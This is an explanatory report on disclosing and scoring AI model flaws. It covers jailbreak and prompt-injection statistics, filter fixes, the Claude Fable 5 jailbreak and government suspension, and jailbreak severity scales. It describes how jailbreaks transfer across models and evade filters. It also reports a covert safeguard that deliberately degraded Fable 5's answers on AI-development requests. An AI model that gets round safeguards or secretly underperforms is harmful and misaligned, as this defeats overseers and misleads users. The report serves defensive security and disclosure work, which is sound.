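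The adversarial category is the smallest, and its count is the least certain. Maugeri's abstract gives no error rate for the classifier, and even a low one would distort the count. If the classifier wrongly put 0.5% of the unrelated records in this category, it would add about 630 false cases, nearly as many as it found there in total. The finding that adversarial records became more common from 2024 is probably more reliable than their exact share, provided the classifier made similar errors every year.

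The records also left a lot out. Some of the attacks on NIST's list hardly appeared, either because they are rare or because nobody requests CVE numbers for them. Descriptions can be very short. Microsoft's description of EchoLeak is one 16-word sentence that does not mention emails or documents. Maugeri recommends that future studies also use the full security notices, CWE labels and more capable language models.

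*Fault Lines in the AI Ecosystem*, a newer study by Girnus, Ciancaglini and colleagues at the security company Trend Micro, found 2,130 AI-related CVE records for 2025 alone, up 34.6% from the year before. That is more than Maugeri found for the whole period from 2021. It is 4.42% of all records published in 2025, according to Black Kite's *The AI Factor*. Fluency Security's *State of AI Vulnerability 2025* (2025) counted only four AI vulnerabilities in 2024 and 13 in part of 2025, because it looked only for flaws in AI frameworks and the ways products implement them. These totals depend far more on how each study defines an AI vulnerability than on any real change from year to year.

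Whichever definition is used, few of the recorded flaws are known to have been exploited. Expel's *The AI CVE exploitation evidence story* examined more than 1,250 records from 50 AI suppliers and found evidence of exploitation for 4.2%, or a little over 50. VulnCheck's figure for all software is 1.4%, but the two security companies may count evidence differently, so AI products are not necessarily three times as likely to be attacked.

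Many security problems in AI projects never reach the CVE list. *Securing the AI Supply Chain* (2025) used keywords and a trained classifier to find 312,868 security-related discussions on GitHub and on Hugging Face, the main website for sharing AI models. Fewer than 0.1% of the discussions had a CVE number. Many people may discuss the same flaw, and some may only be asking for advice, so these figures don't show how many vulnerabilities CVE missed. The discussions covered problems with models and data as well as code, and developers had found no good solution for some of them.

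## Why are flaws in an AI model hard to record and fix?

Even if a flaw in a model gets a CVE number, someone still has to fill in the record. Log4Shell's record is useful because engineers could find the faulty code, trigger the flaw reliably, list the affected versions and release a repaired one. They could also describe the flaw without giving every reader a working attack. Engineers often can't do several of these things for a flaw in a model.

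### Finding the faulty part

Apache's volunteers could identify the lookup feature that caused Log4Shell and switch it off. A language model's refusal to explain how to make a poison comes from billions of weights acting together rather than from one feature, and those weights also help the model write recipes and translate letters. A developer who sees a jailbreak succeed usually can't tell which weights to change, or what else the change would affect. *Coordinated Flaw Disclosure for AI* (Cattell, Ghosh and Kaffee, 2024) lists retraining the model, modifying its architecture and redefining its purpose as remedies, all of which are much broader than editing a few lines of code.

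The cause of a flaw may also be very general. In *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability*, Angell, Brinkmann and He (2025) concluded that jailbreaks exploit not only gaps in safety training but also a basic flaw in models' internal representations, which are the numbers a model computes for a piece of text. If they are right, the faulty part is the way the model represents language, which is too broad to be a useful entry under "affected component" in a vulnerability record.

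Developers can at least say which layer of safeguards failed. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes several layers, including filters that check requests and answers. If a filter misses a request it should have blocked, developers could name that filter in a record, even though the filter is an AI system whose weights nobody can read like code.

Flaws in an AI model are hard to count because the number depends on how the developer chooses to fix them. Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026), in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It*, mention research by one of them that found tens to hundreds of universal jailbreaks in two of four leading models. The CVE rules count flaws separately if they can be fixed separately. A filter that blocks exact wordings would therefore make each of those jailbreaks a separate flaw, while a filter that recognises the whole family would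 make them one.

Flaws in ordinary technology are also hard to record and fix when the mistake is in the design. For example, a fourth variant of the processor flaws Meltdown and Spectre emerged after the first fixes.

### Reproducing a flaw that appears only sometimes

Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so the same prompt can get a refusal once and a forbidden answer the next time. Suppose a finder sends a prompt 100 times and gets the forbidden answer 7 times. The best estimate of the prompt's success rate is 7%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 3% to 14%. If the true rate is 7%, a developer who checks the report with 20 trials has a 0.93²⁰ ≈ 23% chance of seeing no successes and might wrongly close the case.

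Proving that a fix works takes many more trials. If the developer changes something and then sees no successes in 100 trials, the true rate could still be nearly 3%, because a prompt that works 3% of the time has a

(1 − 0.03)¹⁰⁰ ≈ 4.8%

chance of failing 100 times in a row. To put the rate below 0.1% with the same confidence, the developer needs n clean trials, where

(1 − 0.001)ⁿ = 0.05

which gives n ≈ 3,000. Such low rates can matter because attackers can retry. At 0.1%, someone who sends the prompt 1,000 times has about a 63% chance of at least one success, unless the developer notices and stops them.

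All these trials use the old prompt, so they provide little evidence about a reworded one, which may succeed at a very different rate. An attacker whose prompt stops working will probably reword it.

Real attacks are unreliable in this way. Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, ran a public competition in which 464 people made about 272,000 prompt injection attempts against 13 models, and 8,648 succeeded. When the researchers later reran 2,679 of the successful attacks, they often failed even against the same model, although at least half of those against the Claude and GPT models worked again.

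Randomness also makes it harder to agree that a flaw exists. People expect a spam filter to miss some emails, so Cattell and colleagues argue that a report of one missed email is of little use, while a repeatable way past the filter is worth reporting. Some other outputs are unacceptable even once. In less clear cases, a finder can select unrepresentative failures, and a developer can reject a valid report by claiming that the system is within its normal error rate, which outsiders can't check. Cattell and colleagues propose that an independent panel examine the developer's data and decide whether the report is valid. They would also keep the examples from each accepted report and rerun them on later versions, since a flaw can disappear in one version and return in the next.

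Some ordinary bugs are also intermittent, such as those that depend on which of two tasks a computer finishes first. But a programmer can often read the repaired code and show that the order no longer matters, so they don't have to rely entirely on repeated tests to confirm the fix.

### Naming the version

Someone who finds a flaw may also not know exactly which system they tested. Claude, an example Longpre and colleagues give, comes in several model families, versions and modes, and people use it through Anthropic's website, its API or other companies' products. Developers told the researchers that to fix a flaw effectively, they need to know the model, the version, the access channel and the user's location. Most reporting forms have a field only for the model's name, or leave the other details to free text.

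An AI model can change while its name stays the same. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on June 9, 2026, and took it offline on June 12 after a government order. When the model came back on July 1, it had a new filter, so the same prompt could get a different result. Anthropic has since said that its filters may change further as it learns how they behave in practice. Anthropic announced the new filter, but companies do not announce every change. *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) reports that earlier in 2026, developers complained that Anthropic had quietly changed its programming tool Claude Code and made it worse.

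Fable 5 also launched with a safeguard, hidden from users, that deliberately weakened the model's answers when it detected requests related to advanced AI development. Anthropic disclosed this in the model's 319-page safety document and estimated that it would affect about 0.03% of traffic. After an outcry from researchers, the company apologised within about a day and said it would make the safeguard visible. Goldman reports that users were already told when other restrictions, such as those on biology, caused a weaker model to answer instead. A tester who doesn't know about a hidden safeguard may blame the model for a bad answer that the developer intended, or wrongly conclude that a jailbreak produced nothing useful.

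Once the developer has changed the product, outsiders cannot test the old version. If they disagree with the developer about whether a flaw existed, only the developer may be able to check. All hosted software has this problem, and Amazon's record for Kiro Web partly solves it by giving dates in place of version numbers. A finder who notes the time of each test lets the developer look up which model and filters were running, provided the developer has kept that information.

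### One flaw in several companies' models

Zou and colleagues (2023) developed jailbreaks on openly available models and found that they also worked on commercial chatbots from several companies.

The prompt injection competition provides a more recent measurement, on models from 2025. The 44 rerun attacks that had beaten Claude Opus 4.5, the most robust model, worked on the other models 44% to 81% of the time. Attacks that had beaten Qwen3 VL, one of the weaker models, never worked on Opus 4.5 but worked on other weak models 25% to 64% of the time. One group of 63 nearly identical attacks succeeded against nine models and in 21 of the competition's 41 scenarios.

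The 44 attacks are a small sample, and they are prompt injections, so the rates for jailbreaks may differ. Dziemian and colleagues also warn that contestants could adapt an attack from one model to another, which may exaggerate how well attacks transfer. Still, the difference between strong and weak models is large. It suggests that a flaw in the best-defended model is likely to affect other developers' models, while a flaw in a weak model may not affect the best-defended one. The company with the strongest safeguards may therefore have the least to gain from learning about its rivals' flaws.

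The CVE rules don't settle how many records to create when one attack works on models from different companies. Products that contain the same code share a record, but these companies trained their models separately. An attack that works on nine models needs nine records if each model counts as a separate product with its own mistake, but only one if the weakness is more like a protocol that nobody can implement safely.

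A company could check for Log4Shell by searching its programs for the faulty library. AI models have no such shared component to search for, so a developer has to test each model. Angell and colleagues found that a jailbreak is more likely to carry over from one model to another if it is strong against the first and if the two have similar internal representations. Training one model on another's answers also made jailbreaks carry over more often, even when all of those answers were harmless. When deciding what to test first, a developer whose model learned from a competitor's answers should therefore pay particular attention to flaws in that competitor's model.

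Separately designed products can share a weakness outside AI too, as Intel's, AMD's and Arm's processors did with Spectre.

### Retraining, filters and bans

A developer can retrain the model, change the filters around it or ban the people who misuse it. The times below are rough, and much of the comparison is inference, since companies publish few details:

| Fix | Speed | Side effects | Durability |
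|---|---|---|---|
| Retrain the model | Weeks or months, including new safety tests | Unrelated answers may change | Works wherever the new weights run, but new attacks may still succeed |
| Add or retrain a filter | Days or weeks | Blocks some harmless requests and uses more computing power | Good against similar attacks, less so against new ones |
| Ban an account | Minutes, once someone notices the misuse | May shut out honest researchers | The flaw remains, and the person may open another account |

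Retraining can make a model much harder to attack. In the competition's reruns, the same collection of attacks worked 45% of the time on Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and 16% of the time on its successor, Gemini 3 Pro. But Google will have changed much more than the training against prompt injection, so that training may not explain the whole drop. The attacks also came from contests against older models, so the 16% does not measure how well Gemini 3 Pro would resist people attacking it directly.

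Anthropic's fix for a jailbreak of Fable 5 is unusually well documented. Researchers at Amazon had found a way to get the model to identify software vulnerabilities despite its safeguards, and in one case the model wrote code that exploited one. The government responded with export controls that took the model offline. Anthropic then trained a filter that, by its account, blocks the reported technique in more than 99% of cases, and the government lifted the controls 18 days after imposing them. The new filter also blocks harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging. Anthropic does not expect to stop every jailbreak, which it calls "probably impossible" for any model.

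Better engineering can reduce the side effects. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) describes a filter system that flagged 0.05% of live traffic, compared with 0.38% for an earlier one, although some of the flagged requests were presumably real misuse. The system first runs a check on the model's internal calculations that needs little computing, then a more demanding check where needed. This cut the extra computing more than fortyfold compared with one of the paper's other designs. Testers found no universal jailbreak in over 1,700 hours of attempts. This is good evidence that one is hard to find, but, as with a run of clean trials, the next tester may try something different.

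Bans make attacks that take many attempts harder to carry out, but they don't fix the flaw. They also depend on knowing who the user is, which can be difficult. The June order covered only foreign nationals, yet Anthropic suspended Fable 5 for everyone because it couldn't reliably check users' nationality in real time.

### Can a few examples block a whole class of jailbreaks?

Google pays outsiders who report flaws in its AI products, but the programme excludes jailbreaks. SecurityWeek's *Google Offers Up to $20,000 in New AI Bug Bounty Program* reported that Google told researchers such a programme was not "the right format for addressing content-related issues". Barton-Cooper and Gleave quote one of Google's reasons, that fixing jailbreaks "requires long-term, cross-disciplinary efforts". They disagree because some methods let a developer block a whole class of jailbreaks after seeing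 a few examples.

*Rapid Response* (Peng, Michael and colleagues, 2024) tested whether a developer could block six known jailbreaking strategies after seeing one successful example of each. A language model wrote 1,000 variations for each strategy, and the team used these, along with harmless requests, to train a filter. The filter reduced the success rate of new attacks of the same kinds by a factor of more than 240, and of altered versions it had not seen by a factor of more than 15. About 12% of all the test attacks still succeeded when the filter was trained without the variations, compared with about 1.3% when it was trained with them.

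The filter refused only slightly more harmless requests than before. However, the team measured this on the same collection of conversations that had supplied the harmless training examples, so false alarms could be more common in other conversations. The models in the experiment, such as GPT-4o, are also old now.

A more serious limitation is that the researchers wrote the altered attacks themselves, whereas real attackers can keep probing a new filter until they find what it misses. Peng and colleagues say that people who know how the method works might design attacks to evade it. They also warn against relying on quick fixes alone when a single answer could cause great harm. A filter added a day later may still stop a fraudster who needs help with thousands of emails, but it is too late if someone already has the instructions for a weapon.

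Some of Anthropic's experience supports Google's view. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes tests by two government bodies, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation and the UK AI Security Institute. Anthropic patched some of the weaknesses they found, but one universal jailbreak evaded its filters so thoroughly that Anthropic restructured its whole system of safeguards instead of blocking that one attack. Anthropic's proposed rules for grading jailbreaks also allow for flaws that it says "will take a long time to patch".

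Developers need not treat each reported jailbreak as a long research problem, although Google seems right that making a model resistant to jailbreaks in general is one. Anthropic's filter for Fable 5 took less than three weeks, and even a filter that works only until attackers adapt gives the developer time to work on something better. Software companies similarly tell customers to switch off a vulnerable feature until a patch is ready.

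### Weights that nobody can recall

All three fixes depend on the developer controlling the model. Some developers publish their models' weights as files, which anyone can download, copy and run on their own computers. The developer can release a safer version or ask websites to take the old one down, but it can't change or delete the copies people already have. It can't ban these users either, because they have no accounts with it. It can publish a filter alongside the weights, but whoever runs the model can leave the filter out, and further training can make the model stop refusing requests.

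Old versions of software such as Log4j also stay in use, but a company running one could be harmed by the flaw, so it has a strong reason to update. Someone who wants a model to help with a weapon benefits from the flaw and will keep the old weights on purpose.

Prompt injection is closer to the Log4j case, since the attacker makes the model act against its own user. Users have a good reason to install a more resistant version if they hear about one, so a public record of the flaw would be useful even for open-weight models. A record of a jailbreak can still help a business that offers an open model to the public and doesn't want its customers to misuse it, but it doesn't prevent misuse of private copies.

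### When the proof is the attack

A software company can usually publish a useful warning about a flaw without publishing an exploit. For example, companies could update Log4j using only the record of its flaw, while attackers often need skill and time to turn such a record into an attack.

The text that proves a jailbreak works may be the whole attack, and using it may take no more skill than copying and pasting. Barton-Cooper and Gleave consider it unsafe to post a powerful jailbreak on social media before a fix, because people could use it to collect dangerous information. Even after a fix, the text may work on another company's model, or on downloaded weights for as long as anyone keeps them. An embargo on a jailbreak's wording therefore has no obvious end, unlike an embargo on a software flaw, which can end when the patch is out.

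Researchers have responded by publishing less and sharing the rest privately. *Unvalidated Trust* (2025) publishes cleaned-up prompts, scoring rules and summary results, but gives full transcripts only to the affected companies and to reviewers under confidentiality. Dziemian and colleagues gave each participating developer the attacks on its own models and on open models, and gave government institutes in Britain and the US the full set. They published 95 attacks that had worked on Qwen but not on any of the closed models. This protects users of the closed models but not people who run Qwen.

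Withholding a jailbreak's text makes the public record less useful. Other researchers can't check the claimed success rate, and someone with a new jailbreak can't tell whether it is already recorded. But developers need the exact words, since even the quick method that Peng and colleagues tested starts from a real example. A database of jailbreaks therefore probably needs a restricted part as well as a public one, and the restricted part would carry the same risk of theft as Gold Eagle's store of unpatched flaws.

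Some evidence of flaws is too dangerous to store even in a restricted database. Longpre and colleagues warn that if an image model produces sexual images of children, keeping the images as proof or sending them to the developer may be illegal. Few of the 12 reporting systems they examined gave people who find flaws any guidance about this.

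## How is the severity of a jailbreak judged, and by whom?

Anyone who receives a jailbreak report has to decide how urgent it is. CVSS is little help, because most of the harm from a jailbreak falls outside computer systems. In June 2026, Amazon, Anthropic and the US government had no agreed scale to use instead. They disagreed about one jailbreak of Claude Fable 5, and the government restricted access to the model for 18 days.

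### The Fable 5 suspension

Anthropic released Fable 5 on June 9. It uses the same underlying model as Mythos 5, which Anthropic gave only to trusted organisations because it is so good at finding and exploiting vulnerabilities. Fable 5 had much stronger safeguards, but within two days researchers at Amazon had found a way past some of them.

*The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that Amazon promptly told Anthropic about the finding. On June 11, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned it to White House officials during a call about something else. They encouraged him to tell Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, and he did the same day. He added that he was worried about the hacking abilities of every leading developer's models.

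On Friday, officials gave Anthropic 90 minutes to fix the jailbreak or withdraw the models. A letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick arrived at 5:21 p.m. It required government approval before any foreign national, including Anthropic's own foreign employees, could use either model. Anthropic could not check users' nationality, so it had shut down both models for everyone by 10 p.m.

Amazon first used the normal channel for coordinated disclosure, but the flaw reached the government through a phone call between a chief executive and a cabinet member. No better route existed yet; the government's clearinghouse, Gold Eagle, did not open until July. Anthropic had at most three days to fix the flaw before the order, compared with the 90 days Project Zero usually allows.

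The jailbreak may have been only part of the reason for the order. Washington Examiner's *Anthropic meeting with White House to resolve Mythos and Fable AI restrictions* (2026) reported suspicions that a group linked to China had gained access to Mythos 5. According to a Washington Post report cited by Herrera and Nolan, the National Security Agency had been pushing for emergency export controls before Fable's release. Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the Commerce bureau responsible for export controls, told Congress in July that the order "wasn't based on a phone call". He said the government had based it on its own evaluation of the risks, and that other agencies had not reviewed it and did not need to (S&P Global, 2026).

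### Four opinions of one jailbreak

Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) called the jailbreak narrow. The company had seen the technique find a few minor, known vulnerabilities, which other public models could find without a jailbreak. Anthropic later tested eight less capable models, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, and all could produce the one exploit demonstration in Amazon's report.

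Officials were unconvinced. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued in three phone calls that the technique was not a real jailbreak, the Washington Examiner reported. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, replied that Anthropic had prioritised keeping its consumer model on sale over safety. People familiar with Amazon's concerns told Axios that the concerns centred on such demonstrations (*Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders*, 2026). Security teams use them to understand and fix vulnerabilities, but attackers can also use them as a starting point.

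Anthropic also showed Amazon's report to Katie Moussouris, a specialist in vulnerability disclosure who believed she was the only outside expert to have read it. In Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*, she concluded that the model had done ordinary defensive work and that blocking it would mainly hurt defenders. According to Techzine, more than a hundred security experts signed a letter asking the government to withdraw the order. If she was right that no other outside expert had read the report, their letter is better evidence of how much they value the model than of how serious the flaw was.

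A finding from the UK AI Security Institute sounds more serious than Amazon's. On June 9, the institute's red team lead announced "substantial progress" towards a universal jailbreak of Fable 5 (SiliconANGLE, 2026). His team had obtained harmful answers to single questions within hours, and after two more days its jailbreak sometimes worked on longer tasks. Yet press reports linked the order to Amazon's finding. Without a common severity scale, how a finding reached officials may have mattered more than how dangerous it was.

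Lutnick withdrew the controls on June 30, after Anthropic added a filter against the technique. In his letter, he reserved the right to reimpose them if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its commitments, according to Thomas, Freifeld and Seetharaman of Reuters. The failure of the old safeguards had helped prompt the order, but Anthropic says the Commerce Department's own testers, at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, considered both the old and the new safeguards extraordinarily strong.

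### The Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale

While the models were offline, Anthropic and the White House were drafting a framework for judging such risks and deciding when the government should step in, according to the Miami Herald, which cited Politico. In early July, Anthropic published a draft scale called Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS), which it was developing with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners in Project Glasswing.

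The scale has five levels: CJS-0 (informational), CJS-1 (low), CJS-2 (medium), CJS-3 (high) and CJS-4 (critical). Each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below. The scorer first rates the jailbreak on four axes:

| Axis | Question | Scores low if | Scores high if |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | How far does it take attackers beyond the tools they already have? | Public tools or weaker models can do the same | It produces expert-level work or greatly speeds up experts |
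| Breadth | How many targets or tasks does it work on? | It works on a single vulnerability | It works on many kinds of attack |
| Ease of weaponisation | How much effort does it take to turn it into an attack? | It needs skilled prompting and many retries | It works on the first or second try |
| Discoverability | How easily can an attacker obtain it? | It took months of specialist work, or a trusted reporter is keeping it secret | It is already public |

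Capability gain is about skill in hacking and ease of weaponisation is about skill in using language models, so a jailbreak can score high on one and low on the other. Unreliable output lowers the capability gain because the attacker needs expertise to tell good answers from bad ones.

The scorer then adds up the four scores, and the total determines the level. Adding makes sense if each point stands for a similar multiplication of the risk. Suppose one point on any axis makes a jailbreak k times as dangerous. Scores of a, b, c and d then give a risk proportional to

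kᵃ × kᵇ × kᶜ × kᵈ = kᵃ⁺ᵇ⁺ᶜ⁺ᵈ

so adding the scores is the same as multiplying the risks. Anthropic does not set out this reasoning, but it calls the scale "logarithmic in spirit".

A score of zero multiplies the risk by k⁰ = 1, which leaves it unchanged. By this arithmetic alone, a jailbreak that gave attackers no new capability could still reach a high level by being broad, easy and public. The draft prevents this with a rule that if the capability gain is zero, scoring stops and the jailbreak is rated CJS-0.

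The total is a minimum, so scorers may not lower the level. They may raise it if they think the axes understate the danger, for example because the flaw will take a long time to fix or becomes much worse when combined with another. *Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks* (Mitchell, 2026) gives an example from each end of the scale. A public prompt that disables safeguards across many kinds of attack is CJS-4, and getting a model to repeat an SQL injection example from common tutorials is CJS-0.

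Amazon's jailbreak would also be rated CJS-0 on Anthropic's evidence that weaker models could do everything it unlocked. An official who believed that it gave attackers something new would score the capability gain at one or more, then score the other axes too. Using the scale would have narrowed the argument to whether weaker models could do the same work, which both sides could have tested.

### Log4Shell in 2021 and today

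Anthropic illustrates the scale with a hypothetical model that someone jailbreaks to find Log4Shell. In December 2021, before any other tool could find the flaw, the jailbreak would have added greatly to attackers' capabilities, so it gets a higher level. Today every scanner detects Log4Shell, so the same output adds no capability and the jailbreak is rated CJS-0.

Log4Shell's own CVSS score is still 10.0. The two results are compatible because CVSS rates the flaw in Log4j, which is as dangerous as ever on unpatched machines, while CJS rates what the jailbreak adds to an attacker's options.

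| | CVSS basic score | CJS level |
|---|---|---|
| What it measures | How easy an attack is and how much harm it could do | What a jailbreak adds to existing tools, and how soon attackers could use it |
| Who maintains it | FIRST | Anthropic, with its partners |
| Who scores | Often the supplier, sometimes also the NVD or CISA | The developer, since the draft names no outside scorer |
| When it changes | When analysts learn more or change their minds | Also when public tools improve or the technique leaks |
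| Whether judgement can override it | No, the result follows from the analyst's choices | Yes, but only upwards |

CJS counts facts that can change, such as whether an exploit exists, which CVSS leaves out of its base score. A CJS level is therefore more useful when first calculated but less useful a year later, so a record of a jailbreak should give the date of the score and the tools the scorer compared the jailbreak with.

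### Choosing the baseline

Comparing a jailbreak with existing tools is reasonable, because blocking a model from doing what any scanner does hinders defenders and barely slows attackers. But the scorer has to decide which tools count. For instance, a competitor's model might do the same work only after someone jailbreaks it, and jailbreaks vary widely in difficulty.

*Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), by the research organisation FAR.AI, estimates what an attacker would have to spend to reliably get help with chemical, biological or cyber attacks from four leading models. It reports that Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol resisted its attacks, while the safeguards of Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro could each be broken for under $300. An attacker with $300 can therefore get some help already, and a realistic baseline for judging severity would include that help. But a flaw in a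 well-defended model would then look less serious because a competitor's safeguards were weak.

Scorers could also miss a series of small gains. If each new model finds 10% more vulnerabilities than the last, and scorers always compare a jailbreak with the previous model, every jailbreak shows only a small gain. After ten such gains, a model would find about 2.6 times as many vulnerabilities (1.1¹⁰). Comparing against a fixed baseline, such as the tools available in a particular year, would show this growth, but it would be a weaker measure of what a new jailbreak adds now.

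Scorers may disagree even about a single baseline. If Fable 5 completes a task nine times in ten and a weaker model once in fifty, one person could conclude that the weaker model can do the task and another that it can't. Anthropic has not reported any test of how often independent scorers reach the same level. CVSS defines its choices more closely, yet many users in Wunder and colleagues' survey contradicted their own earlier scores. Using five broad levels should hide some small disagreements, but disagreeing over whether capability gain is zero or one can change the result completely.

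### Scores for other kinds of harm

The CJS scale covers only cyber misuse, so it would not apply to a jailbreak that produced instructions for a biological weapon or helped with fraud that involved no hacking. Barton-Cooper and Gleave suspect that outside pressure, more than the severity of the risk, explains why Anthropic handles cyber jailbreaks more openly than other jailbreaks.

Most of the axes could also be used for biology, but capability gain would be much harder to measure. Someone scoring a cyber jailbreak can run the model's code on a test machine and see whether it works. Nobody can safely test instructions for a pathogen that way, so a scorer would have to rely on the opinions of experts, few of whom could be allowed to see the output.

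Bug bounty programmes need scores for any subject, because they have to decide what to pay for. 0DIN's *Jailbreak Evaluation* sets out one such programme's formula, which gives a score from 0 to 10:

10 × (0.25 × BV + 0.15 × BM + 0.3 × RT + 0.3 × FD)

BV is the share of tested suppliers whose models the jailbreak works on, and BM is the share of tested models it works on. RT measures how well the jailbreak adapts to different subjects, and FD measures how dangerous the output is. All four run from 0 to 1.

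Under 0DIN's formula, a jailbreak that works on one supplier out of five and two models out of twenty, but adapts to any subject and produces extremely dangerous answers, scores 10 × (0.05 + 0.015 + 0.3 + 0.3) = 6.65. One that works on every model and every subject but produces harmless answers scores higher, at 10 × (0.25 + 0.15 + 0.3 + 0) = 7.0. The formula has no equivalent of the CJS rule that stops the scoring at zero, though 0DIN's eligibility threshold may exclude the harmless jailbreak.

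0DIN's formula also rewards a finder for showing that a jailbreak affects many companies, which CJS does not measure directly. 0DIN's formula is therefore better for deciding how many developers to warn, while CJS is better for deciding how worried to be about one model.

Neither score reflects where a company uses the model. Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* points out that the same jailbreak is far more dangerous in an AI agent that controls a company's servers than in a customer service chatbot. OWASP, a non-profit known for its lists of common security risks, is developing an AI Vulnerability Scoring System (AIVSS) that covers jailbreaks, poisoned training data, flaws in agents and other AI flaws. AIVSS had reached version 0.8 by mid-2026 and borrows from SSVC, which takes an organisation's situation into account.

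Benchmarks such as the one from FAR.AI grade a model's defences as a whole. MLCommons, an industry group that runs AI benchmarks, tested 39 models and found that none was as safe under jailbreak attack as in normal use. Results like these help a customer choose a model, but a developer can't use them to decide which reported jailbreak to fix first.

### Developers grading their own flaws

A low severity score can be worth a lot of money to a developer. Anthropic had filed to go public when the order took its two best models off the market, and Herrera and Nolan called the controls an existential threat to the company. Anthropic listed models that others could test, which makes its claim that the jailbreak added nothing new more credible than a bare assertion, although Anthropic chose the tests.

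The rule against lowering a level doesn't stop a developer from scoring the axes leniently in the first place. The capability gain score matters most, because a zero there ends the process. It is also the hardest score for an outsider to dispute, because the developer knows more than anyone else about what its model can do.

Amazon reported the flaw even though it had invested at least $13 billion in Anthropic, which shows that partners don't always protect each other. The government was not a neutral judge. It had already fallen out with Anthropic over military uses of the company's models, and the Pentagon had labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk.

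Resilient Cyber argues that a body with wider membership, preferably OWASP, should take over the scale. Its author has a stake in that choice as a founding member of OWASP's AIVSS project, but the argument is sound. Software suppliers often score flaws in their own products too, but FIRST sets the scoring rules and others can publish a different score.

In November, the Frontier Model Forum, whose members are Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, proposed a CVSS-style rating of its own. *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* (Ferreira, 2026) reports that the rating considers capability gains, scope and ease of deployment, which closely match three of Anthropic's four axes. Six competitors are less likely than one company to accept rules that favour a single developer, but all six would benefit from rules that made jailbreaks in general look minor.

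Publishing the score for each axis, as CVSS users publish the vector, would let outsiders see which part of a rating they disagree with. For cyber jailbreaks, outsiders could often check the capability gain without seeing the jailbreak, by giving the task that the model completed to other public models.

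## How do AI developers share model flaws with one another?

Leading AI developers warn one another about flaws in their models mainly through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry non-profit. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft founded it in 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined later. In March 2025 all six signed an agreement to share information about flaws and threats. The US government has been planning a wider centre for AI security since July 2025, but the centre does not seem to have opened.

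### The six-company agreement

The Forum spent about a year working out the scope and the legal protections with its members' experts and lawyers. Members share only if they choose to, and only other members receive the information. According to the Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement*, the agreement covers three kinds of information:

| Category | What it covers | Examples |
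|---|---|---|
| Vulnerabilities, weaknesses and exploitable flaws | Anything that could compromise a model's safety, security or intended working | Jailbreaks, poisoned training data |
| Threats | Attempts to get into a model or manipulate it without permission | Who the attackers are, how they work, what traces they leave |
| Capabilities of concern | Abilities that could cause harm on a large scale | Help with weapons, hacking, acting without human control |

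A jailbreak clearly qualifies under the agreement, so members, unlike CVE numbering authorities, don't have to argue over whether it is a vulnerability. But the agreement covers only serious dangers to national security and public safety, such as advanced cyberattacks and chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. It probably wouldn't cover a jailbreak that only helps someone forge an invoice.

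Vulnerability databases have no equivalent of the third category. A model that can find zero-days is not faulty, but competitors may want to know about it because their next models may be able to do the same.

The agreement also limits what recipients may do with the information. The Frontier Model Forum's brief *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (May 2026) lists nine permitted uses, all for safety or security. For instance, a company may use a competitor's jailbreak to test its own model or train a filter, but presumably not to advertise that its own model is safer. These limits make it less risky for a company to share information that reveals how its product works. The Forum also says its arrangements protect intellectual property and comply with antitrust law. It does not appear to have published the contract, so outsiders can't tell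 what happens to a member that breaks the rules.

### What the companies have exchanged

The Forum started with briefings on work its members were publishing anyway. When Anthropic published several jailbreaking vulnerabilities, for example, the Forum helped notify researchers at the other companies.

In February 2026, the Frontier Model Forum's *Progress Update* reported that members had since shared all three kinds of information, including security vulnerabilities, improved safety protocols and repositories of jailbreaks. A repository is more useful than a description because a developer can test its own model against every entry and train a filter on them. Peng and colleagues' experiment suggests that a few real examples of each kind can be enough for that training.

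Members also used the agreement to write guidance and build test data for dual-use prompts. These are requests, such as a detailed question about a virus, that could come from a scientist or from someone planning an attack.

By May, the Frontier Model Forum said the sharing had led to "concrete safety and security improvements across member firms". That is plausible, but the Forum gave no numbers and named no flaw that a member had fixed as a result. Its members support it financially, and nobody independent seems to have checked the claim.

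The jailbreak of Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 should have been a good test of the agreement, since Amazon found the jailbreak, Anthropic had to fix it, and both companies had signed the agreement. But published accounts do not mention the Forum, and it is unclear whether OpenAI, Google, Meta or Microsoft received the technique, perhaps confidentially, in time to try it on their own models.

In February the Frontier Model Forum also planned to pilot sharing with companies outside its membership, starting with other frontier AI developers. In May it was still "working to" expand. Its programme page, *FMF Information Sharing*, lists no update after the May brief and no announcement of a pilot. Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration* noted that summer that neither SpaceXAI, which makes Grok, nor any startup was a member. Outside companies could take part without joining,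 so an unannounced pilot could have begun, but there is no public sign of one.

Companies outside the Forum could gain a lot from joining. In the prompt injection competition, attacks that beat the strongest model often worked on the others too, and FAR.AI's testers found that Grok 4.5's safeguards took few resources to break. But they found the same of Gemini 3.1 Pro, and Google has belonged to the Forum from the start, so membership does not guarantee strong safeguards.

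### Sharing, reporting and responding

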